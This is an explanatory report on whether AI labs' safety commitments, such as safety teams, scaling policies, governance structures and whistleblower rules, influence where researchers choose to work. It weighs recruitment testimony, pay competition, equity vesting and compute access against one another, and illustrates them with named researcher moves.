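# Do AI companies' safety commitments affect where researchers choose to work?

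## What AI companies promise about safety, and how researchers choose an employer

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete for a small pool of researchers and engineers. They also make safety commitments, which include anything a lab publicly promises or sets up to limit the risks of its AI, from a research team to a clause in its corporate charter. Some people in the industry think these commitments help a lab hire and keep staff. That is hard to establish, partly because a researcher who picks one lab over another is also choosing a salary, a boss and a research agenda.

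### What a candidate can see

Someone considering a job at an AI lab can look for four kinds of commitment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a convenient inventory. The institute, a nonprofit, gathered evidence on nine AI companies up to early June 2026, and seven outside experts graded the companies.

1. A safety team is a group whose main job is to make models safer. Anthropic has several, among them an interpretability group, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, and a "frontier red team", which probes models for dangerous abilities.
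2. A safety plan is a published document in which a lab sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, the company promises to keep filters and access controls on any model that could significantly help a person with basic technical training to make a biological weapon.
3. A governance structure is the legal arrangement that decides who controls a lab and whose interests it must serve. At OpenAI a nonprofit foundation controls the business, which is a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company that must also advance a stated mission.
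4. A whistleblower policy is a lab's set of rules on how staff may report concerns, to whom, and with what protection. OpenAI publishes its version, the Raising Concerns Policy, which includes a reporting hotline and a ban on retaliation.

How much a candidate learns from this varies a good deal. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked on their safety teams. OpenAI and Anthropic named their teams but gave no headcount, so an outsider knows that the teams exist but little about their influence inside the company. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

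The problem with safety plans is that they change. Anthropic issued nine versions of its plan between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company promised in the first version to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In the current version, Anthropic separates what it expects to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A researcher who joined because of the plan in 2023 was therefore relying on rather different commitments from one who joined because of it in late 2026.

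Parts of these plans are also becoming legal requirements. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document explaining how its practices correspond to Californian and European rules, while keeping its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation. California now requires frontier developers to give staff an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers. If the law requires the same measure of every lab, that measure gives a candidate no reason to prefer one lab over another.

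Governance is even harder for job applicants to assess, since few of them read securities filings. Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation. It also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five people with no financial stake in the company who can eventually appoint most of its board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator thezvi reviewed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October for a stock market listing, and concluded that a special class of share lets the founders overrule the Trust if the employees side with them.

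Recruits may be unable to read a company's full whistleblower policy before they join. The Future of Life Institute names "prospective staff" among the people who can judge a policy once a company publishes it, but Meta shows its full policy only to its own personnel and gives outsiders a summary. Policies also differ in scope. In an earlier round of answers to the Future of Life Institute, xAI listed only breaches of law as explicitly covered, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind also listed breaches of their own safety plans and pressure to suppress concerns. Companies also differ on non-disparagement agreements, which are contract terms that forbid current or former employees to criticise the company. Anthropic publicly gave up such terms in its severance agreements in 2024. Meta has enforced one against a former director who wrote a memoir about working there.

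### Four stages of a job decision

Researchers decide whether to apply to a company, whether to accept an offer, and later whether to stay. A safety commitment can affect one of these decisions without affecting the others.

Applying takes little effort. A strong candidate can write to four labs in a week, so safety commitments affect applications mainly through a lab's reputation. Often it is the lack of a commitment that matters, because a person who thinks a lab is reckless never applies, and the lab never finds out. Accepting an offer is different because it rules out the alternatives. A candidate with two offers can compare the salaries, projects and safety plans. If the offers are close, a safety commitment may decide the choice, even though it would never have outweighed a large difference in pay.

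After a year in the job, researchers no longer depend on published documents. They can see whether the safety team gets the computing power it asks for and whether managers delay a release when the team objects. A safety plan that helped persuade them to join may no longer matter to them, or may make them think worse of the company. Analysts usually measure this stage by the retention rate, the share of people hired at a given time who still work there after a set period. This measure is imprecise because people also stay out of habit or to wait for their shares to vest.

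Leaving an employer takes an active decision, and contracts can make it harder. In *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, the *Fortune* reporter Beatrice Nolan (2025) notes that Google DeepMind reportedly holds some researchers to paid non-compete periods of six to twelve months. A non-compete can keep researchers at a company even when they care a lot about a promise it has broken. Other researchers may leave over a broken promise that they never considered when joining. The best-known case is Jan Leike, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, complained that the company put "shiny products" ahead of safety, and went to Anthropic. His complaint is good evidence about why he left, but weaker evidence about why he chose Anthropic over other places that would have hired him.

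### Safety staff and capabilities staff

It also matters whether the decision is made by safety staff, who work on making a lab's models safer, or capabilities staff, who work on making them more capable. Safety staff look for labs with safety teams because that is where the jobs are. An interpretability researcher can hardly join a lab that does no interpretability, and her choice would look the same if she cared only about interesting work and had no opinion on catastrophic risk.

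Capabilities staff have no such practical reason to prefer a lab with a safety plan. Engineers who speed up training runs can do that at any frontier lab, so if a safety plan draws them to one, it must be because of their conscience or because they want that company on their CV. Their departure would also hurt the lab's next product soonest. The claim that competition for talent pushes labs towards caution therefore depends largely on how these engineers choose an employer, and a finding that safety researchers prefer labs with safety teams gives it almost no support.

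The groups overlap. The Future of Life Institute asks companies to separate immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into giving forbidden answers, from longer-range research. Someone who builds a filter good enough to let a lab release a powerful model earlier has arguably done the work of both groups.

### What people say and what they choose

The main testimony that safety commitments attract staff comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that the company has recruited thousands of people and that "many joined because we were known for some responsible or positive practice". He does not say how many joined for this reason or distinguish safety staff from capabilities staff.

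He describes a stated preference, which is what people say they value or would choose, as when a new recruit tells her future boss that the safety plan was why she joined. Such statements can be sincere and still mislead. The commentator thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates for a job at Anthropic have to show that they fit its culture, and that citing a safety practice is a way to do so. Rivals who hear the same story may then overrate how much the practice matters to recruiting. The sample also leaves out people who declined, since a chief executive hears reasons from those who accepted.

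A revealed preference is a preference that people show through their actual choices. A researcher who turns down a better-paid offer from Meta to join Anthropic reveals a preference that is harder to fake than a remark in an interview. But she chose between whole jobs, and the safety plan is only one part of each, so her choice doesn't show how much it mattered to her.

Economists try to put a price on individual features of a job. A compensating differential is the pay a worker gives up for a feature she likes, or the extra pay she demands for one she dislikes. Suppose a researcher accepts $900,000 a year at a lab with a safety plan she admires when a lab without one has offered $1 million. If the jobs are otherwise identical, the plan is worth at least $100,000 a year to her. Pay gaps between whole companies are harder to interpret. A lab that needs 50 people and can find 50 enthusiasts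 for its safety work can hire them all at a discount. If it grows to 500 people and pays everyone on one scale, it has to offer enough to attract the least interested of them, so the discount shrinks or vanishes even though the original 50 care as much as before.

Candidates also have to decide whether to believe what they read. A costly signal helps because it requires a sacrifice that an insincere company would be unwilling to make. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract, an applicant could reasonably take that more seriously than a page of values on a careers site. The sacrifice has to be real and the act has to be voluntary. Amodei has listed decisions that he says required sacrifices from his company. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi grants that they did, but argues that in several cases other considerations forced the company to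 act. By this standard, a promise to pause in future circumstances is a poor signal, because a lab gives up very little when it publishes the promise and can rewrite it before it has to pause.

Sorting occurs when people with different values end up at different employers. For example, a researcher who fears losing control of AI might join Anthropic, while one who finds that fear overblown might join the French company Mistral, whose leaders play down such risks. Sorting can change what researchers argue for inside each lab, even if each lab has as many talented people as before. It also makes simple comparisons between workforces unreliable, because Anthropic's staff could worry more about risk than Mistral's even if neither company had influenced anyone's opinions.

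### The causal question

Would the same person have chosen differently had the commitment been absent and everything else the same?

Whether safety commitments affect where researchers work is a stricter question than whether researchers like or mention them. Suppose 100 researchers join a lab and 60 of them name its safety plan as a reason. The 60 measures how researchers explain their choice. If 95 of the 100 would have joined without the plan, it changed the decisions of five people.

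No one can observe the same person choosing an employer both with and without a safety commitment, so studies have to rely on other comparisons, such as between labs or within one lab over time. In the 2025 figures that Nolan reports, Anthropic had a higher retention rate than OpenAI, but she also lists other things Anthropic offered, including autonomy for researchers, flexible working, clear career paths, and a model that software developers liked. Any of these could explain the difference. Comparing one lab before and after it changes a commitment keeps the founders and the office the same, but the share price, the quality of the latest model, and what rivals pay may also change. No known study has isolated the effect of a safety commitment on job choice at a frontier lab.

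Holding "everything else the same" also excludes a commitment's indirect effect through colleagues, which may be important. Suppose a commitment attracts ten admired researchers in a lab's first year, and 200 people later join to work with them. If asked, the 200 would truthfully say they came for the colleagues, and nearly all of them would still come without the commitment if the colleagues were there. The commitment has almost no direct effect on them, but without it the colleagues might never have joined. People who disagree about whether safety or colleagues decide a job choice may sometimes be describing the same events, with some looking at why people joined and others at what brought their colleagues there first.

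### Where the views part

People give three answers to this question. The most hopeful is that safety commitments attract researchers and thereby improve the whole industry. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". A lab adopts a responsible practice, candidates choose the lab because of it and tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies adopt the practice to avoid losing more candidates. A more skeptical answer is that researchers choose on pay, colleagues and career prospects, and that safety is a welcome extra or a reason they give afterwards. The most suspicious answer is that commitments do attract researchers but do not restrain the company, which gains their skill and goodwill and behaves much as it would have anyway.

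People disagree partly about how much safety commitments affect where researchers choose to work. Amodei's argument depends on the effect being substantial, and so does the suspicion that commitments are recruiting tools. People who think researchers choose based on pay and colleagues expect the effect to be small. Amodei and those who suspect a recruiting tool also disagree about what labs do next. The Race to the Top works only if rivals copy the safety practice itself. If they copy only the announcement, or if the first lab drops the practice after the staff arrive, candidates have responded as Amodei describes but nobody is any safer.

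If safety commitments attract researchers, a lab that breaks one should lose some recruits and staff, whereas if pay and colleagues decide, hardly anyone should move. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a replacement. These retreats are a poor test of what draws researchers, because all four labs made them. Researchers who care a great deal about such pledges but want to keep working at the frontier have no obviously stricter lab to move to, so outsiders can't distinguish them from colleagues who stay because they don't care.

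## The view that safety commitments win talent

Dario Amodei illustrates the Race to the Top with a story about hiring. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), he recalls that Anthropic had one of its early teams work on interpretability, although the subject had no commercial use for three or four years. This work often attracted recruits, and he told them, "The other places you didn't go, tell them why you came here." He says other companies soon had interpretability teams too.

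Amodei accepts that this copying removes Anthropic's advantage. The company then has to find another responsible practice that its rivals lack, and hopes in this way to "bid up the importance of doing the right thing". The strategy doesn't require the rivals to be sincere, and he thinks some of them took up interpretability only because they feared looking irresponsible.

Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, argues that hiring can offset the "safety tax", the staff and money that a lab puts into safety while a competitor can spend them on better models. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), he says that a lab with better people can absorb this loss, and that many of Anthropic's best people joined because they wanted to put resources into safety. He adds that some very good managers would refuse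 to run a company whose approach to safety troubled them. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.

Some outsiders make a similar case. The journalist Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, suggested that engineers might avoid companies they thought reckless for fear of being blamed when something went wrong. This fear could influence even capabilities staff who care more about their reputations than about catastrophe. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries* (2026) argues that once every lab can pay millions, pay no longer distinguishes one from another, and mission is the only way left to attract staff.

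### What each step needs

The argument assumes that enough scarce researchers care about risk, and that some of them work on capabilities. Karnofsky believes that safety motivates some capabilities staff. But Wiblin, who interviewed him, quotes his estimate that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries left the AI companies, because others would take up the capital and much of the talent. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the claim that losing such people would seriously hurt a company competing with rivals. Perhaps both are true if the race is close, because a few engineers could then decide which lab leads even if losing them barely slowed the field as a whole.

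These researchers then have to work out which lab is safer. Karnofsky says he would never pitch Anthropic to a recruit based on one governance mechanism or one safety plan. He would go through a list of 20 things the company has done and ask the recruit to judge the whole record. This is sensible advice, but it makes the view harder to test, because if candidates judge the whole record, a lab might drop any single pledge without losing any researchers.

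Researchers must also be willing to give something up, either by taking a lower offer or by staying when a rival offers more. The evidence for this has become harder to interpret because Anthropic reportedly now pays more than any other lab. When a lab has both the best pay and the best reputation for safety, it is hard to tell which one led a researcher to join. According to The Next Web, a source told Axios that Amodei worries that new hires are coming for the money.

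A lab also has to stay at the frontier to keep recruiting well. Karnofsky imagines rivals greeting a slowdown at Anthropic as "good for our recruiting", because some researchers want to be on the frontier and to win. A safety commitment that makes a lab fall behind could therefore drive away more people than it attracts. A lab gains a recruiting advantage by being somewhat more careful than its competitors, but that may be well short of the caution needed to address the risks.

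In the last step, a hiring advantage makes the industry safer. For that to happen, rivals have to lose people they want, understand why, and respond with safety measures instead of money. Wiblin pointed out to Karnofsky that xAI was still hiring after its chatbot Grok had identified itself as Hitler. Karnofsky replied that even xAI has some kind of safety plan, but granted that it may care less than others. A lab that recruits mainly from people who don't worry about risk has little reason to copy other labs' safety measures.

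Some AI companies have copied a rival's safety commitments. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its safety plan, says the first encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar plans within a few months, and GovAI counts 11 companies that have followed since 2023. It is unclear whether competition for staff caused this. Anthropic doesn't mention recruitment in that assessment, and governments were also asking for such plans. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation the company published, its co-founders list regulation, customers' views and "the kinds of people who wanna work at different places" as forces that push rivals to follow. Copying can also lower standards, and GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own plans.

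### The economics of a shared mission

Economists have a theory of workers who care about their employer's mission. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) studies organisations such as public bureaucracies and private nonprofits, whose staff often believe in the mission. It finds that matching employers with workers who share their mission makes organisations more efficient and reduces their need for strong financial incentives.

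A small example shows why. Suppose a project is worth $800,000 to a lab if it succeeds, and the chance of success, e, depends on how hard a researcher works. Effort gets increasingly tiresome, so reaching a chance of e is as unpleasant to her as losing e²/2 million dollars. The lab pays her a bonus of b million dollars for success. Because she believes in the mission, she also values success itself at θ million. Her expected gain is e(b + θ) − e²/2, which is greatest when e = b + θ. The lab's expected profit is e(0.8 − b), which, given her response, is greatest when b = (0.8 − θ)/2.

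If the researcher doesn't care about the mission, the lab offers her $400,000 and the project has a 40% chance of success. If she values success at $200,000, the lab offers $300,000 and the chance of success rises to 50%. The lab's expected profit rises from $160,000 to $250,000, and she is better off too.

A rival can outweigh the appeal of a lab's mission by offering enough money. In the example, a lab whose mission she values at $200,000 can keep her with a $300,000 bonus until a lab whose mission has no value to her offers more than $500,000. Above that, she leaves unless her employer raises her pay. A researcher would have to value a lab's mission extraordinarily highly to turn down the $100 million packages that Meta reportedly offered in 2025.

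The theory supports the first half of the Race to the Top much better than the second. It explains why believers might gather at one lab and work hard there for less pay. But under the theory, a rival has no particular reason to change, because it can hire people who are indifferent to the mission and pay them larger bonuses. Rivals would copy the safety practice only if they ran short of good researchers who are indifferent to the mission.

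Besley and Ghatak also warn that matching can entrench conservatism and resistance to innovation. At an AI lab, staff who joined because of a safety plan may resist attempts to weaken it, but they may resist a better plan just as hard.

### Which commitments should persuade a candidate

An informed candidate knows that talk of safety helps labs recruit. Suppose a reputation for safety brings in recruits worth $10 million to a lab. If a published promise is enough to earn that reputation, any lab will publish one, since doing so costs almost nothing. Now suppose a lab can earn the same reputation only by delaying a product, at a cost of $20 million. A lab that is indifferent to safety would lose $10 million by delaying, so it won't. A lab that values the extra safety itself at $15 million would come out $5 million ahead, so it will delay, and she can take the delay as evidence that the lab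 values safety.

The signal gets weaker as talent becomes more valuable. If the recruits were worth $30 million, the indifferent lab would also delay its product. That is fine for Amodei's purposes, since the public gets the delay whatever the motive, but it is a problem for a candidate who is relying on the lab to behave well after the recruits have arrived.

Karnofsky is most enthusiastic about safety measures that Anthropic can make easy for competitors to adopt. This is a problem for the view as a whole, because measures that spread easily give a candidate little reason to prefer the lab that uses them. Demanding measures are more convincing to candidates, but rivals have more reason to avoid them.

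Anthropic's decision to delay releasing a model might qualify as a costly signal. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had arguably had the chance to release a model before ChatGPT, but waited because it did not want to start a race. He thinks the decision had "real commercial consequences" and set the company's culture. Outsiders can't check what Anthropic gave up, and at the time the delay could have influenced only candidates who had been told about it.

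### People who gave safety as their reason

When Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, he wrote that he was excited "to continue the superalignment mission", his old team's work on controlling future powerful AI. Lazzaro points out that his new job sounded almost identical to the old one, and infers that Anthropic's commitment to safety may have made the difference. The comparison is useful in that the employer changed while the work hardly did. But OpenAI had never given his team the resources it promised, so the move also gave him a chance to do the job properly, which could lead a researcher in any field to leave.

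Anthropic's co-founders give mixed reasons for their career moves. One recalls choosing OpenAI because it was a nonprofit and a place to focus on safety. Another liked the nonprofit status and the mission, but also had friends there and thought the organisation badly needed management help. Jared Kaplan says he works on AI because he got bored with physics and wanted to spend more time with his friends.

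In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains why he left a foundation, where he had led research on AI risk, for a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model. He says that he speaks only for himself and that he showed the essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it. His choice between a foundation and a lab differs from an engineer's choice between two labs.

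Accounts of refused offers often come from the employer. Amodei said that many of his staff at Anthropic had turned Meta down and that some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg" (Fortune, 2025). He also declined to raise individual salaries to match Meta's offers, which he considered unfair. Staff staying without a matching raise supports the view that safety commitments win talent. But Amodei was competing with Meta for staff when he said this, and an engineer who liked her team or expected Anthropic's shares to rise might also have turned Meta down.

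Even sincere researchers can misremember why they joined a lab. One of Anthropic's co-founders says that people frequently join out of scientific curiosity and later come to share the company's concern for safety. If asked two years later why they work there, they may sincerely cite safety, even though it played no part in their decision to join. Published accounts are also incomplete, since people who choose a lab for the money rarely write about it publicly.

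Acceptance rates at least reflect actual decisions. SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), an article by a venture capital firm with one of Anthropic's recruiters, reports that candidates accept 88% of Anthropic's offers for technical roles and 95% for sales and related roles. It attributes Anthropic's hiring success mainly to its mission. But the recruiter says that Anthropic turns away excellent candidates who don't share that mission, so the people who receive offers are unusually likely to accept. Concern about AI risk also seems unlikely to explain why sales staff accept more often than engineers.

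### What the view predicts

If safety commitments win talent, a lab that drops one while its rivals keep theirs should lose people and have to pay more to replace them. It should have to pay more for the engineers who build models as well as for safety staff.

The view also predicts that rivals that lose staff will soon adopt the practice that drew people away. A lab whose managers think pay determines where researchers work will raise its offers instead, as Meta did. People who believe that commitments recruit staff without restraining the company also expect rivals to copy them, but only the parts that candidates can see.

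The best test of whether competition for talent leads labs to improve their safety practices would be a practice that matters to staff but not to customers. Anthropic's co-founders say that customers choose its model because they consider it safer, so a rival might copy Anthropic's filters against misuse to attract customers, without considering recruitment. Few customers read whistleblower policies, so if a lab improved its policy after losing staff to a competitor with a better one, and before any law required it to, competition for talent would be the most likely explanation.

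According to Amodei, a lab gains a hiring advantage when it adopts a new practice and loses that advantage when other labs adopt it too. Comparing labs after they had all adopted the practice would therefore show no advantage, even if the labs had all copied it to compete for talent.

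## The view that pay, colleagues and prospects decide

A researcher can care about AI risk and still choose an employer for other reasons. She also wants good pay, colleagues she can learn from, enough computing power to test her ideas, some say over what she works on, and a company she expects to lead the field. Labs differ widely on all of these, and she can compare two salaries more easily than two safety plans. On this view, safety commitments affect her choice only when the jobs are otherwise nearly equal, which is rare.

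### Meta's 2025 recruiting campaign

In the summer of 2025, Meta's models had fallen behind, and the company tried to catch up by offering people very high pay to join. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set up a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs and courted recruits himself. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), some offers exceeded $100 million for the first year, and Wired put the largest packages at $300 million over four years. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Meta's spokesman called such figures false. The Decoder (2025) reported that Meta's technology chief also disputed Sam Altman's claim of $100 million bonuses but confirmed that the company had made very large offers to a few senior people.

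Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had recently helped found a startup, about $125 million over four years, according to *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. He declined, but according to Storyboard18, he talked it over with peers and then accepted about $250 million.

Meta also hired from its closest rivals. Fortune (2025) named four researchers who left OpenAI together in June, including Jiahui Yu, who had led its perception team. At least two engineers reportedly left Anthropic (Jackson, 2025, *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta*).

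Several other researchers turned Zuckerberg down for jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an investor quoted by Fortune (2025). Wired reported that Meta also approached Thinking Machines Lab, a startup run by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Meta reportedly offered several of its staff between $200 million and more than $1 billion each, and nobody accepted. Meta disputed the report and said it had approached only a handful of people. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025) suggested that the startup's mission explained the refusals. But the founders also owned shares in the startup, which investors valued at $12 billion, so they may have stayed because they expected those shares to rise in value.

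Some of the loyalty was also short-lived, so a refusal doesn't prove a lasting preference. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, turned down a package worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Entrepreneur. He joined Meta a few months later. NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab* reported that five founding members were at Meta, and Tech Times' *Meta Raids $12B AI Startup Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) later put the number at seven or more. Tulloch is the only one of them known to have refused an offer before joining, and it is unclear whether Meta raised its offer or he lost faith in the startup.

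Meta couldn't count on keeping the people it hired either. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Tulloch was going and had stayed only until the company launched its new Muse models. Luke Metz left Thinking Machines early in 2026 to return to OpenAI, and by August he was at Meta, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). Safety commitments can hardly explain moves like Metz's unless his opinion of each lab's safety changed within months.

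### How rivals responded

Altman first boasted that nobody important had accepted Meta's money. Fortune (2025) reported that an exodus began within days and that OpenAI's research chief wrote an anguished memo to staff. Altman then told them that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". OpenAI still spent heavily to keep its staff. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, the company gave out more stock than its competitors, let new employees take ownership of their stock options sooner, and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million.

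Google made a similar concession by awarding top researchers special stock options that they could cash in sooner than usual, according to Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*. Anthropic was the exception, since Amodei refused to raise individual salaries to match Meta's offers. He told an interviewer that Meta was trying "to buy something that cannot be bought", meaning belief in the mission.

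None of these accounts describes a lab responding to Meta with a new safety commitment, which is some evidence against the Race to the Top. But Meta was competing on money, so its rivals had good reason to respond with money. Their response doesn't show what they would do if they were losing people to a more careful lab.

### Shares and stock market listings

Much of a researcher's pay comes as shares that become hers gradually, usually over several years. If the lab's value rises quickly, she gives up a lot of money by leaving before she has received them all.

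Suppose a lab grants a new researcher $4 million in shares, a quarter of which she receives each year. After one year the lab's value has tripled, so her remaining shares are worth $9 million, or $3 million a year. If a rival offers the same salary and new shares worth $1 million a year, moving would cost her $2 million a year. If her employer then breaks a safety promise that she would have given up $500,000 a year to see kept, she is angry but stays, because she would lose more by moving than the promise was worth to her.

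The same financial calculation applies at careful and reckless labs. xAI, where the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, hired more than a dozen researchers and engineers from Meta in 2025. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, advertised its greater potential for share growth. A rival can also pay recruits for the shares they give up, as Meta did, but this costs more as the value of the lab they are leaving rises.

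A stock market listing strengthens the incentive because it lets employees sell shares that were previously hard to sell. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, and Anthropic filed publicly in October. Google has been listed for two decades, and its shares are unlikely to multiply in value as a young lab's might. For *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) interviewed five current and former DeepMind staff, who named the appeal of stock in OpenAI and Anthropic among the reasons for recent departures. The same incentive makes the staff revolt at OpenAI in November 2023 harder to interpret, since employees who demanded Altman's return also had shares to protect.

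Low turnover at a fast-growing lab is therefore poor evidence that employees approve of its safety record. A stock market listing may eventually make money matter less, though, because early employees who can sell their shares can afford to take a worse-paid job, or none, on principle.

### Computing power, freedom and the lead

Researchers at the frontier test ideas by training models, which takes large numbers of expensive chips. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, made this point in The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*. If a lab gives a researcher a title and very high pay but too few chips, she can do little research.

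Access to computing power also influences what researchers work on. In The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, says that computing power, promotion and "the glory of the big training run" draw some researchers at top labs to language models, even though their real interests lie elsewhere. Anna Goldie, who left Google to co-found a startup, says that she obtained about as much computing power outside as Google had offered her to stay, and that she no longer needs permission from ten layers of management.

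Freedom to publish matters too. Google DeepMind introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on some papers, and Zeki Data, the company behind the figures in Nolan's article, thinks this may have weakened the lab's appeal. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 expected a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Nolan doesn't mention safety among the reasons for leaving. But a researcher could object to the new rules on grounds of academic freedom or safety, because they reportedly made it harder to publish work exposing weaknesses in Google's products.

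Staff also complained about Google's position in the race. In June 2026, Kahn noted, its best models often ranked outside the top five. By October the company had released Gemini 4 Argon, which, according to Kantrowitz in *Sundar Pichai*, beat OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models on several kinds of benchmark. If researchers follow the lab they expect to win, hiring should become easier for Google after Argon, even if the company changes nothing about safety.

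### Shazeer and Jumper

In June 2026, two of Google's best-known researchers announced within days of each other that they were leaving. Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer design behind most current language models, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins with AlphaFold, went to Anthropic.

Shazeer said that he looked forward to working with OpenAI's "exceptional team". Financial Express' *‘Only took 10 years’* notes that he gave no reason for leaving Google. One possible reason is access to computing power. Mint's *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that, shortly before he left, he told one of his teams that Google was cutting the team's computing power in favour of another project. He was already very rich, as Google had paid $2.7 billion in the deal that brought him back in 2024.

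His first departure, in 2021, fits even less well with the idea that caution attracts talent. He left in frustration because Google was slow to release the chatbot he had helped build. People believe he also wrote an anonymous memo that called the company too bureaucratic and risk-averse. Google's hesitation was not a published safety commitment, but his reaction shows that a capabilities researcher may see caution mainly as an obstacle.

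Jumper thanked his colleagues and called Google DeepMind a "special place" but did not make his reason for leaving clear, according to Hindustan Times' *Nobel-winning AI scientist John Jumper said he was leaving Google DeepMind*. Changes in his work may explain his move better than Anthropic's reputation for safety does. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reports that Google DeepMind reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors and that Jumper and his colleague Jonas Adler moved to a team improving Google's coding tools. Anthropic, meanwhile, was expanding in biology. Kahn, who has interviewed Jumper many times, doubts that money was his main motive and thinks he would have left only for a better scientific opportunity. In The Indian Express' *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, a financial analyst offers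 a more general explanation, that OpenAI and Anthropic can promise less bureaucracy and more focus on building superintelligence.

When Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May, he said he expected the next few years at the frontier to be "especially formative" and wanted to get back to research, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic*. His new team was to use Anthropic's model to speed up the training of later models, which is capabilities work.

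Farewell posts are weak evidence of why people leave, because people leaving a powerful company have good reasons to be polite. Some do state moral objections publicly. René Mayrhofer, who directed security for Google's Android platform, resigned the same month and wrote that management had "lost its moral compass", referring to its AI deal with the Pentagon. His case shows that a senior employee can object publicly, but others who share his view may stay silent. The known circumstances suggest that Shazeer and Jumper were motivated by computing power and scientific work, and there is no public evidence that safety was a reason.

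### Applicants with little choice

Few candidates are stars with several offers, and the market has become much harder for junior ones. SignalFire (2026) found that entry-level hiring was down about 65% from 2019 at 12 large technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, and about 76% at early-stage startups. The 2025 graduates of leading American computer science programmes were 45% less likely than the class of 2022 to get a job at one of the large companies, and twice as likely to call themselves founders.

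When offers are harder to get, fewer graduates can choose between them. Suppose a graduate applies to ten companies and has an independent 5% chance at each. She has about a 40% chance of getting at least one offer and, if she gets one, about a one in five chance of having another to compare it with. If her chance at each company falls by 65%, to 1.75%, her chance of getting any offer falls to 16%, and her chance of having a second if she gets one falls to about one in thirteen.

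A graduate with only one offer can't choose between employers on the basis of their safety plans. She can refuse to apply to a lab she thinks reckless, but that is a sacrifice when jobs are scarce. SignalFire's 65% figure covers all kinds of entry-level work and leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, so it reflects the wider market rather than hiring at those labs. Someone with a strong doctorate in machine learning may still have several offers. But many other young engineers have to find someone who will hire them before they can consider which lab is safest.

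### When the offers pay alike

People who believe safety commitments matter to researchers can accept nearly all of this. They can say that researchers choose between most offers based on pay, but consider their values when the pay is about the same. Jackson also thinks that mission often matters more once salaries are so enormous that they seem alike, and points out that most young AI researchers entered the field before it was a sure way to get rich. That is a plausible account of their motives, but it isn't evidence about which offers they accepted.

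By this argument, safety could matter more as competition for staff intensifies. Suppose a researcher would give up $100,000 a year to work at a lab with a safety plan she trusts. She has one offer from such a lab and one from a lab without a plan. Either lab might pay up to $1 million a year more than the other, with every difference in that range equally likely. The plan changes her decision only when the second lab pays more, but by less than $100,000, which happens 5% of the time. If the labs match each other's offers more closely, so that the gap never exceeds $200,000, the plan changes her decision 25% of the time, even though she cares about safety no more than before.

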